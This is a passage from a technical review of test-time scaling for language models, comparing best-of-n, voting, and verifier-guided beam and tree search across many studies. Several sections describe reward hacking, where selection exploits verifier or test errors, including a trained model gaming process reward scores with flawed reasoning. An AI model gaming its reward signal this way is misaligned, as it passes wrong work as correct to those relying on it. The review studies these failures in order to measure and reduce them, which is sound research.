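Voting levels off for a different reason. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that its accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on how often the generator gives each answer. With unlimited draws, the vote returns the generator's most common answer, so a limit near 43 percent means the correct answer is the most common one on about 43 percent of problems. A correct answer that appears once in 1,000 draws raises coverage but has no effect on the vote.

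Average accuracy can stay level as votes are added while accuracy on some problems falls. Suppose the generator answers the kennel problem correctly, with 147, in 30 percent of draws and answers 56 in 40 percent. A single draw is correct 30 percent of the time, but a vote over many draws almost never is. Extra votes help on problems where the correct answer is the most common and hurt on the others. Weighting votes by score can correct this kind of error. If solutions that reach 147 average a score of 0.8 and those that reach 56 average 0.5, the weighted totals are in the ratio 0.24 to 0.20, and 147 wins.

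The reward model's failure is more informative, because a reward model could in principle have picked out a rare correct solution. Brown and colleagues checked whether the correct answers came from nonsensical reasoning that no verifier could have recognised. They found that the reasoning was usually sound, so a better verifier could have selected it. Of 105 solutions to arithmetic problems whose answers matched the answer key, 96 were soundly reasoned. Even among problems that the model solved less than 10 percent of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong.

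That check covered the easier arithmetic set, so it offers less assurance about MATH. Brown and colleagues also report that a model with only 160 million parameters, which solves 0.27 percent of MATH problems per draw, reaches 57 percent coverage in 10,000 draws. Some of those successes are probably lucky guesses, so the gap between coverage and selected accuracy somewhat overstates what a perfect judge of reasoning could recover.

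Newer reward models have not eliminated the decline. *RoBoN* (2025) proposes drawing candidates from several generators and compares this method with ordinary best-of-n for up to 256 draws. Ordinary best-of-n became significantly less accurate at larger n on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and MinervaMath. According to the paper, the likely cause was reward hacking, in which selection exploits errors in the scores. Drawing from several generators reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

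Brown and colleagues found a flat curve up to 10,000 draws. The difference between that result and this one shows how much the outcome depends on the verifier, generator and problems. Iyengar's results with Weaver, described earlier, also suggest this, since the same scoring system chose answers well on MATH-500 but poorly on GPQA.

### Hidden tests for code

Researchers can both select and judge programs by running them, so it is easy to use the same tests for both. When Brown and colleagues gave a model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues instead of one, the share of issues with at least one passing attempt rose from 15.9 to 56 percent. These figures count any wrong program that passed the tests as a success.

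The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3 percent of the issues. Of 122 programming contest problems in a separate dataset, 35 had tests that rejected solutions the dataset listed as correct. A curve measured with such tests reflects errors in the tests as well as the generator's errors.

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the fuller tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to measure true quality. Both benchmarks consist of short programming tasks. The models ranged from older open ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Each generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and the weakest Command model generated 1,000 on HumanEval.

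The experiments measured each model's precision ceiling, the highest accuracy that resampling could reach with an unlimited budget. Weaker models had lower ceilings. For many of them, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could match it.

Poor tests on some tasks caused much of this effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90 percent of accepted programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. The limits are also uncertain for the weakest models, because precision cannot be measured on tasks where no program passed. The weakest Command model still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts.

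The fuller tests are also imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the fuller tests, mostly because of a fault in how those tests compared large numbers. They also examined ten of the remaining wrong programs by hand. Some had logical errors, some were too slow for large inputs, and some mishandled unusual inputs. A few tasks don't specify how to handle unusual inputs such as an empty list, so a program counted as wrong may only follow a different interpretation of the task. Stroebl and colleagues expect this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this.

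The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a score of 1, a wrong program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8, and a score of 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they set no penalty for computation.

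Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B explains why the number is so low. It treats 58 percent of the tasks as easy, with an 87 percent chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 percent chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These assumptions imply the following results per 100 tasks:

| Attempt | Correct programs added | Wrong programs added |
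|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Fourth | 1.6 | 2.5 |

After one rejection, 83 percent of the unsolved tasks are hard, and after two rejections, 97 percent are. If a wrong program is as harmful as a correct one is useful, a third attempt does more harm than good. If it is twice as harmful, a second attempt also does more harm than good. If it is more than roughly five times as harmful, the model should not attempt the tasks at all.

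The best number of attempts was much higher for some models. With more attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama and the Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. A low limit on attempts therefore does not suit every model, and a developer would have to measure the best number for each model and each cost.

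**Code quality.** Wrong programs that passed the original tests were also harder to read. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow rules on naming, comments and length, and sampled 50 programs per HumanEval task for each rule. For every model, programs that passed only the original tests broke the rules more often than correct programs did. Hard tasks produce a disproportionate share of the wrong programs, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

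### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

Iyengar used the same HumanEval programs to measure the original tests' false positive rate. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost steadily with ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of the finding that weaker models submit wrong programs more often.

The two percentages have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues' limit depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose that a weaker model is correct 10 percent of the time and a stronger one 85 percent, that the tests accept every correct program, and that the false positive rates are the two extremes Iyengar found. Out of 1,000 programs each:

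| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong but accepted | 14 | 47 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 12% | 5% |

The stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs, which outweighs the higher chance that each one passes the tests. Its wrong programs probably pass more often because they tend to fail only on unusual inputs that a short test suite omits, while a weak model's often fail on any input. The benefit of a stronger generator is still smaller than its accuracy suggests. If the tests had accepted only 1.5 percent of the stronger model's wrong programs, 0.3 percent of its accepted programs would have been wrong.

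Reward models show a similar effect, but a developer can correct it. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90 percent of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether correct or wrong. Ordinary unit tests have no threshold to raise, so the developer would have to write more tests.

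Accepting wrong programs is the main danger in a long search, but rejecting correct ones can matter more in a short search. Iyengar also analysed an agent that repairs real software issues, with a language model scoring each repair. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, discarding every repair that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the agent could not replace correct repairs that the verifier had rejected.

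### Errors introduced on purpose

In all these studies, the researchers worked with whatever errors the verifier already had. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model proposed N short sequences of movements, and the verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, and then the process repeated.

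This differs from picking one finished answer because the robot makes many such choices in one task and cannot take back a movement. The advantage is that researchers can use an exact copy of the simulator to see what every chosen movement really does. Khattar and colleagues gave the verifier one of three faults: it misplaced objects, with random errors of typically 10 centimetres, it simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or it simulated one that responded too strongly. They tested 60 task cases with N between 1 and 75, and ran each case ten times per setting.

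Taken together, more candidates still helped a little.

| Average over all 60 cases | N = 1 | N = 75, faulty verifier | N = 75, exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Selection with the faulty verifiers achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations. Safe completion also varied with the type of fault. At N = 75, it was 44.5 percent with misplaced objects, hardly better than with no selection, and about 48 percent with the two faults in the arm's response.

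In some groups of tasks, larger searches made results worse. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, when the verifier overestimated how responsive the arm was, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent as N rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. On one task in which the robot hands over a soda can, when the verifier got the positions of objects wrong, safe completion fell from 50 to 10 percent as N rose from 5 to 75.

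These figures should be read with caution because Khattar and colleagues picked the examples after seeing the results. The drop from 82 to 70 percent amounts to six episodes out of 50, and the soda task had only ten episodes per setting. With 18 repetitions per case, the rate near human hands still fell from 77 to 64 percent, while the rate with an exact verifier stayed above 80 percent. A similar decline on some obstacle-avoidance tasks became weaker. In both groups, the verifier's score for the chosen movements also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so the declines don't fit the usual pattern in which the proxy score rises while quality falls.

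Overoptimization was clearer in a task with a frying pan, where extra candidates mainly led to the choice of movements that the learned verifier overrated. As the number of candidates, N, rose from 5 to 75, the verifier's average score for the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the exact simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The rate of safe completion stayed near zero with this verifier but reached 100 percent with an exact one.

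The clearest evidence of the mechanism comes from decisions that Khattar and colleagues saved and replayed. At each one, they discarded every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring of the rest. This rule chose a movement that was actually unsafe at 95 decisions when given the first 5 candidates, and at 161 when given all 75. Part of the rise may come from 268 decisions that counted only in the larger searches, because the verifier predicted that all of the first 5 candidates were unsafe. The remaining unsafe choices are hard to prevent by filtering, since the verifier predicted that they were safe. Softer selection rules had modest success.

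### When the curve flattens and when it turns down

The way a search uses the verifier's scores affects how results change as more answers are sampled. In a majority vote, an overrated solution gets only one vote, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects gives it no more weight than any other accepted candidate. In both cases, the average result tends to level off. Best-of-n selects by the highest score alone, and Gao and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues and *RoBoN* all report declines under this rule.

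A best-of-n curve that eventually falls can look level over a wide range of n. If Gao and colleagues' formula is set to peak at n = 54, the gain is 95 percent of its maximum at n = 16, practically all of it at 64, and 95 percent again at 256. A study that tested only those three values would probably report a plateau. Better verifiers reach their peak later, so a study that finds no decline may simply not have tested a large enough n.

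Averages also hide declines. The mean of several curves of the form d(α − βd) has the same form, so a good fit to the average does not show that individual prompts follow the average curve. Suppose α is 1 for every prompt, and β is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0.5 for the rest. The average gain peaks at about 43 draws. By then the prompts with β = 0.5, which peak at about 6 draws, have lost 44 percent of their peak gain, while those with β = 0.1 would keep improving far beyond any practical number of draws. The robot experiment has the same pattern on a small scale, with a slight improvement overall and a loss on some groups of tasks.

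Whether a curve levels off or turns down can depend on what it measures. On Stroebl and colleagues' programming tasks, the expected share of tasks solved cannot fall as the number of attempts grows, but the net value of those attempts can fall if wrong programs are penalized.

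## Experiments on search guided at every step

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether guiding search with a verifier is worthwhile, partly because researchers counted computation differently and partly because some measured coverage while others measured the accuracy of the final chosen answer.

### An early lead that reverses

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions independently. They tested the generators Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, using process reward models and value models as verifiers.

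With one finished solution per problem, beam search guided by a process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken it. The lead shrank and then reversed with both generators, on both benchmarks and with both kinds of verifier. At 32 solutions, beam search trailed repeated sampling most on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data.

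A reversal like this can happen because guided solutions tend to fail together. Suppose an unguided solution is correct 30 percent of the time and a guided search stays on a viable path 60 percent of the time. With one solution each, guidance leads by 30 points. With eight independent unguided solutions, at least one is correct 94 percent of the time. But if eight guided solutions all continue the same early step, they still all fail 40 percent of the time.

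Measuring sample size in finished solutions favored beam search, because the generator wrote eight candidate steps for every path that the search kept. One guided solution therefore required generating roughly as much text as eight independent ones. If both methods generated the same amount of text, beam search's early lead would be smaller, and the reversal would come sooner.

The comparison was less favorable to guided search in another respect, because it measured coverage, which assumes that the system always picks a correct answer if it has generated one. Repeated sampling gets full credit for one correct solution among 32, although a real system might not select it. A guided search that produces fewer distinct answers, but more copies of the right one, could still return the right answer more often.

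### Losing every viable partial solution

To find out why beam search failed, Yu and colleagues looked for the step at which the search ran out of viable partial solutions. They tested viability by generating 4 or 16 completions of each partial solution. Between 77 and 89 percent of failures were selection failures, in which the verifier had discarded every viable partial solution.

This test misses some viable partial solutions. If completions succeed 10 percent of the time, four will all fail with probability 66 percent, and sixteen will all fail with probability 19 percent. These misses could bias the results in either direction. A selection failure can look like a generation failure if the test misses a viable candidate that the verifier discarded, while a path can look lost before the step where the generator actually failed if the test misses one that the verifier kept.

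The share of selection failures also depends on how many candidates the generator writes. If a fifth of continuations are viable, a set of 8 candidates has no viable one 17 percent of the time, and a set of 32 less than 0.1 percent. With enough candidates, nearly every failure is a selection failure, even with a good verifier. The high percentages therefore show where searches failed, but the fact that guided search did worse than repeated sampling is better evidence that the verifiers did harm.

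Yu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of two ways to rely less on the verifier. One, stochastic selection, chooses which partial solutions to keep at random but favours those with higher scores. If the verifier gives a wrong partial solution 0.9 and a right one 0.6, keeping only the top score always discards the right one, whereas choosing one in proportion to score keeps it 40 percent of the time. The other has the generator complete partial solutions once without further selection.

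A follow-up, *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025), reports higher coverage when the search accounts for uncertainty in the value model's scores. The improvement was largest on unfamiliar problems, as one would expect if verifier error causes much of the loss. The journal version of the original study, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2026), has a narrower title that refers to beam search. A search that can return to earlier branches might avoid some of these failures.

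### Tree search against best-of-n

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several such searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The experiments used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the same family.

Greedy search drew 6 or 20 candidate steps and kept the best. Beam search kept 4 partial solutions and drew 6 continuations of each. Greedy best-first search always extended the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search completed each new branch and used the verifier's score for the finished solution.

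| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score of last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 202 |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

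No guided search was significantly better than best-of-8, although beam search generated about 2.5 times as much text as best-of-8 and Monte Carlo tree search generated 11 times as much. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8 percent of problems, so choosing better among them could have raised accuracy by up to seven points without guiding the search.

Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates than with 6, although more candidates can only raise the best score at a given step. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps drawing candidate steps until a higher score no longer seems worth another draw. It reached at most 71.4 percent. Greedy best-first search produced a final answer only about half the time.

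The results varied between test sets. On one set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7 percent, while best-of-8 scored 74.0 percent. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0 percent and best-of-8 72.6 percent. On the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, tree search solved 15 and beam search with cumulative scores solved 14. Best-of-8 solved 9, or 12 when it multiplied the step scores, and the eight independent solutions included a correct answer for only 13 problems. These counts are small, but they leave open the possibility that guidance helps on hard problems.

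The experiment tested most methods at only one search budget, so it cannot show whether accuracy would rise and then fall as the search grows. It also tested only one generator with one verifier.

### Less reliable scores at earlier steps

Cinquin and colleagues also found that the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This fits the strong average rank of Monte Carlo tree search among the guided methods, since that method used only the scores of finished solutions. Joo and Klabjan cite the pattern to support their assumption that verifier errors shrink towards the end of a solution.

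Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect verifier, because an early step does not settle the outcome. Suppose half of all early steps lead to a correct answer 40 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent of the time. Even if a verifier gave exactly these probabilities, its scores would have a correlation of only 0.41 with the final result. A low early correlation therefore means that early scores give the search less information, but not necessarily that the verifier is wrong.

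The scores also correlated less with correctness on new kinds of problem than on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the verifier's training problems. The gap persisted until about 30 steps before the end, beyond which both correlations were similarly low. Differences in difficulty between the problem sets may explain part of the gap, but Yu and colleagues, using different models, also found larger losses on unfamiliar problems.

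### What process reward models overrate

Some of these errors come from the training labels. Zhang and colleagues found that labels made from completions can mark wrong steps as good and right steps as bad.

A common shortcut for labelling steps can spread one error over many of them. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, that finds the first wrong step by binary search. It tests the middle of a solution, then the middle of the half that should contain the error, and so on, so a 16-step solution needs about 4 tests instead of 16. OmegaPRM labels all steps before the supposed error as correct and all later ones as wrong. If a completion in the first test reaches the right answer by luck, several steps can be mislabelled.

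Human labels have a different problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, 73.1 percent of steps are correct but only 14.2 percent of whole solutions are. Most wrong solutions contain many sound steps before the first error. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a verifier trained to predict each label separately therefore learns to approve steps that look plausible.

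On PRMBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect reasoning steps, the verifier that Cinquin and colleagues had used approved 95 percent of the correct steps but also 69 percent of the wrong ones. The reported precision implies that about 86 percent of the steps were correct, so approval raised the chance that a step was correct only from about 86 to 89 percent.

Beam search compares scores rather than accepting or rejecting steps, so a lenient threshold would not affect it. But Agrawal and colleagues found that the verifier also separated correct steps from wrong ones poorly at other thresholds. They retrained it on pairs of right and wrong continuations of the same partial solution. The retrained verifier accepted 47 percent of the wrong steps, and accuracy improved in both guided search and best-of-n.

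The retrained verifier rejected 13 percent of correct steps, up from 4 percent. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as the lesser harm because false rejections mainly slow a search down. That is true of repeated sampling, but beam search permanently discards a rejected branch. Guided search still improved in their tests, which suggests that the verifier's better separation of correct from incorrect steps outweighed the harm from these rejections.

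**Wording and logic.** Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made controlled changes to existing solutions and measured how the scores of two process reward models changed. Rephrasing a solution, or making it wordier or terser, usually changed the score by less than 0.1. The verifiers were much less consistent about changes that made the reasoning wrong:

- When a solution was paired with an unrelated question, the score from Skywork's verifier typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen verifier often kept its score high.
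- When false assumptions were inserted, the Qwen verifier gave some solutions the lowest possible score but left many others almost unchanged. Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the models detect fluent reasoning more than correct reasoning, but their tests support only the narrower conclusion that some logical errors barely affect the score. A good verifier should ignore changes of wording, and a solution to another question may contain no false step. Failing to notice that a solution answers the wrong question still matters in search, however. In the kennel problem, the answer 56 comes from correct arithmetic for a kennel with one dog of each breed, so a verifier that checks steps without comparing them with the question could approve it.

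Snell and colleagues found both repetitive and extremely short solutions in heavily guided searches. Repetition may not lower the score, because restating a true result is not an error and need not change the chance of success. Short solutions can have an advantage when the search judges a solution by its lowest step score, because they have fewer steps that could be scored too low. If each step independently has a 5 percent chance of an undeservedly low score, a two-step solution avoids any such score about 90 percent of the time, and a ten-step solution about 60 percent.

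The way a search combines step scores can also introduce bias. When Cinquin and colleagues added up the step scores, a rule that favours longer solutions, best-of-8 accuracy fell from 72.7 to 67.6 percent. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model to maximise process scores from each of two verifiers. It wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning with one verifier and minimal text with little substance with the other. In both cases, scores became high while accuracy stayed low. Training changes the generator, so search with a fixed generator may not reach such extremes.

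In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues study solutions from several open models that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning. Such solutions complicate both the evidence on guided search and the training labels. For example, Yu and colleagues would count a partial solution as viable if a faulty completion happened to reach the right answer.

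Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to which branches a search should keep. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) gives an example in which beam search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success, because the step started from a strong position, and drops a weaker branch. Suppose one partial solution has a 60 percent chance of success, and its two possible next steps lower this to 55 and 50 percent. Another has a 30 percent chance, and its next step raises it to 45 percent. A beam of two keeps the branches at 55 and 50 percent and drops the one at 45, even though it was improving. *Rewarding Progress* proposes adding a measure of progress to the score. The two kept branches still have the better chance of success at that point, so the change helps only if progress or variety predicts what later steps can achieve.

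### Where guidance pays

Despite these errors, guided search has often done better than unguided generation. In an early comparison, Snell and colleagues tested it on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-n easily exploited its errors. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset differed too much from PaLM 2's, so they trained a new verifier on completions from their PaLM 2 model.

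With this verifier, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n at small budgets. As the budget grew to 256 solutions, this advantage shrank, and beam search was often less accurate than best-of-n. Lookahead search, which generates extra text to score each step, generally performed worse than the other methods at the same budget.

How well beam search worked depended on the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently better. On the hardest level, no method made much progress. Choosing the search method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with a budget of 16 generations, but this figure excludes the compute for the 2,048 attempts used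 to estimate difficulty.

More recent gains extend beyond mathematics. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. They used the process reward model math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm with three generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Generator | Single sample | Beam width 4 | Share of errors removed |
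|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 12% |

Mistral, the weakest of the three generators, gained the most percentage points, but all three lost a similar share of their errors. Mistral may have gained more mostly because it started with more errors. The verifier was also a Mistral model, which could have made it better at judging Mistral's text.

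At width 4, the search drew 16 candidate steps at a time, while the baseline drew one. When Dalal and colleagues guided the same search with perplexity instead of the verifier (perplexity measures how predictable text is under the generator), Qwen's accuracy stayed flat, Llama's fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's fell by 3.9. The verifier therefore supplied useful information, and the improvement did not come from the extra text alone. But the experiment did not include best-of-16 with the same verifier, which might have improved accuracy as much.

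Dalal and colleagues also derive a largest useful number of candidates,

1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)),

where Δ is the correct candidate's lead and σ is the noise in the scores. This is too pessimistic as a stopping rule. It assumes exactly one correct candidate however many the generator draws, and marks the point where the best wrong score is expected to catch up with the correct one. With a lead equal to the noise, the formula allows only two candidates. Yet with one viable candidate among four, greedy search picks it 55 percent of the time under the same kind of noise, compared with 25 percent for a random choice. The tested widths went no higher than 4, so they do not show where a process reward model would stop helping.

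Guided search can also let a small model match a much larger one. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model guided by a process reward model was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a 3-billion-parameter model with a search method chosen for the setting outperformed one with 405 billion. The best method varied with the generator, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. These comparisons do not show that guided search beats best-of-n with the same amount of compute.

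### Why the results disagree

Guided search's advantage over its baseline differed across the four main experiments. The cost column below compares how much text the generator wrote and excludes the compute used to run the verifier.

| Experiment | Baseline | Cost relative to baseline | What it measured | Result for guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Best-of-n | About equal for beam search | Accuracy of final choice | Ahead at small budgets, often behind at large ones |
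| Yu and colleagues | Repeated sampling | About 8 times | Coverage | Ahead with 1 solution, behind by 16 |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Best-of-8 | 0.7 to 11 times | Accuracy of final choice | No significant gain |
| Dalal and colleagues | Single sample | Up to about 16 times | Accuracy of final choice | Gains of 3 to 9 points |

The difference in baselines helps explain why Dalal and colleagues' gains are compatible with Cinquin and colleagues' null result. Best-of-8 already benefits from the verifier, so guided search has less to add. Much of the remaining difference comes from how many solutions the generator can produce. Guidance is most useful when it can produce only a few and most would otherwise start badly. With many independent solutions, at least one is likely to start well without guidance.

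The findings on problem difficulty are harder to reconcile. Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped on fairly hard problems and hurt on easy ones, whereas Yu and colleagues found its worst deficits on hard problems. The results probably differ because Snell and colleagues measured whether the final choice was correct, while Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the chance that at least one solution is correct. Suppose the generator solves a problem 2 percent of the time. Sixty-four independent solutions have 73 percent coverage but contain only about one correct answer on average, which a weighted vote will usually miss. Guided search can produce many correct solutions from one good branch and win the vote, even if it more often discards every viable branch and finds no correct solution.

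On an easy problem, independent sampling almost always finds a correct answer, and that answer usually wins the vote. Guiding the search with a verifier can then improve little, but it can still produce more copies of a solution that the verifier overrates. Snell and colleagues similarly attribute the decline on easy problems to search amplifying misleading features that the verifier has learned.

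How well a verifier fits the generator and the problems probably also matters. Snell and colleagues got useful guidance only after training their verifier on their own generator's solutions, and two groups found weaker performance on unfamiliar problems. But a good fit is not enough to ensure a benefit, since Cinquin and colleagues used a generator and verifier from the same family and found no average gain. Dalal and colleagues' mathematics verifier improved average results across subjects it had not been trained for, so a close fit is not strictly necessary either.

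### Reasoning models

Most of these experiments used small generators that write short solutions, about ten steps long in Cinquin and colleagues' tests. Current reasoning models write much longer text, in which they can try several approaches and correct their own mistakes. A wrong step is then less likely to ruin a solution, and labels that mark every step after the first error as wrong become misleading. Discarding one branch may do less harm if the model can recover on another, but guiding the search may also help less.

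*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested models with up to 235 billion parameters on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Wider beams lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. The search ranked text by the model's own probabilities, not with a learned verifier, so the study extends Dalal and colleagues' finding about perplexity to larger models but does not test process reward models.

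In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a learned verifier, a value model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to guide DeepSeek models. The search scored blocks of text, so they did not have to divide long reasoning into steps. Combined with a final vote weighted by the value model's scores, the search improved more with extra computation than majority voting did. Guidance can therefore work on reasoning models. However, majority voting does not use the value model at all, so this comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from guiding the search and how much from weighting the final vote.

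## Experiments that change the search rule and keep the verifier

If always choosing the top-scoring candidate causes much of the damage, a developer could reduce it by using the same scores less greedily. Researchers have tested several less greedy rules, both for choosing among finished answers and for steering the search.

A fair test compares a new rule with best-of-n at the n where true quality peaks. A rule that reaches a higher peak gets more out of the same verifier. If a rule only prevents the decline after the peak, it does no better than stopping best-of-n there, though it helps when nobody knows where the peak is. Most of these rules also have a setting to tune, and tuning it well can require the same knowledge of true quality as finding the best n.

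### Pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues, whose bounds show that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, propose a rule that limits how much more likely the search can make any answer. A number β sets how cautious the rule is. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
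3. Go through a second set of draws one at a time, accept each with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score, and return the first one accepted. Candidates below the cutoff never pass.

If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns one more ordinary draw. In the experiments, the search reused the first set of draws as the second, and if no candidate passed, it used best-of-n instead.

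The four kennel solutions had scores of 0.85 (answer 56), 0.80 (147), 0.60 (147) and 0.10 (49). With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.48 and the acceptance probabilities are 71, 61, 23 and 0 percent. If these four solutions were typical of the generator, the rule would return 147 in 54 percent of searches and 56 in the rest. Best-of-4 always returns 56.

A candidate's weight is the factor by which the rule changes its probability. The largest possible weight is (R − λ)/β, which does not grow with N, whereas best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. In the earlier example, 1 percent of candidates are worthless but get the top score. With β = 0.03, the rule makes them about 8 times as likely, so about 8 percent of searches return a worthless candidate however large N becomes, compared with 63 percent for best-of-100.

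Average quality in this example is 0.85 with β = 0.03, slightly above best-of-n's peak of 0.82. It falls to 0.77 with β = 0.2 and 0.63 with β = 0.001, so a poor choice of β loses the advantage. A developer who knew where the fault was could raise average quality to nearly 1 by rejecting every candidate with the top score.

The guarantee uses the verifier's typical error ε and the coverage coefficient C. Once N is large enough, roughly R/β times a logarithmic factor, the loss is at most a constant times

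ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the total loss then matches the lower bound for any algorithm, up to a constant. None of the three terms depends on N, so for any fixed β, expected quality never falls below a certain level. Quality can still decline towards that level if a smaller search happened to do better. The best β depends on ε and C, which developers rarely know, but it need not change when the search budget grows.

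Huang and colleagues tested the rule with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH, and MMLU questions in mathematics and chemistry, using 20,000 answers per problem. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while pessimistic sampling kept improving. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from the generator Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 candidates and the best β.

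| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +14.3 | +7.6 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +24.5 | +25.4 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
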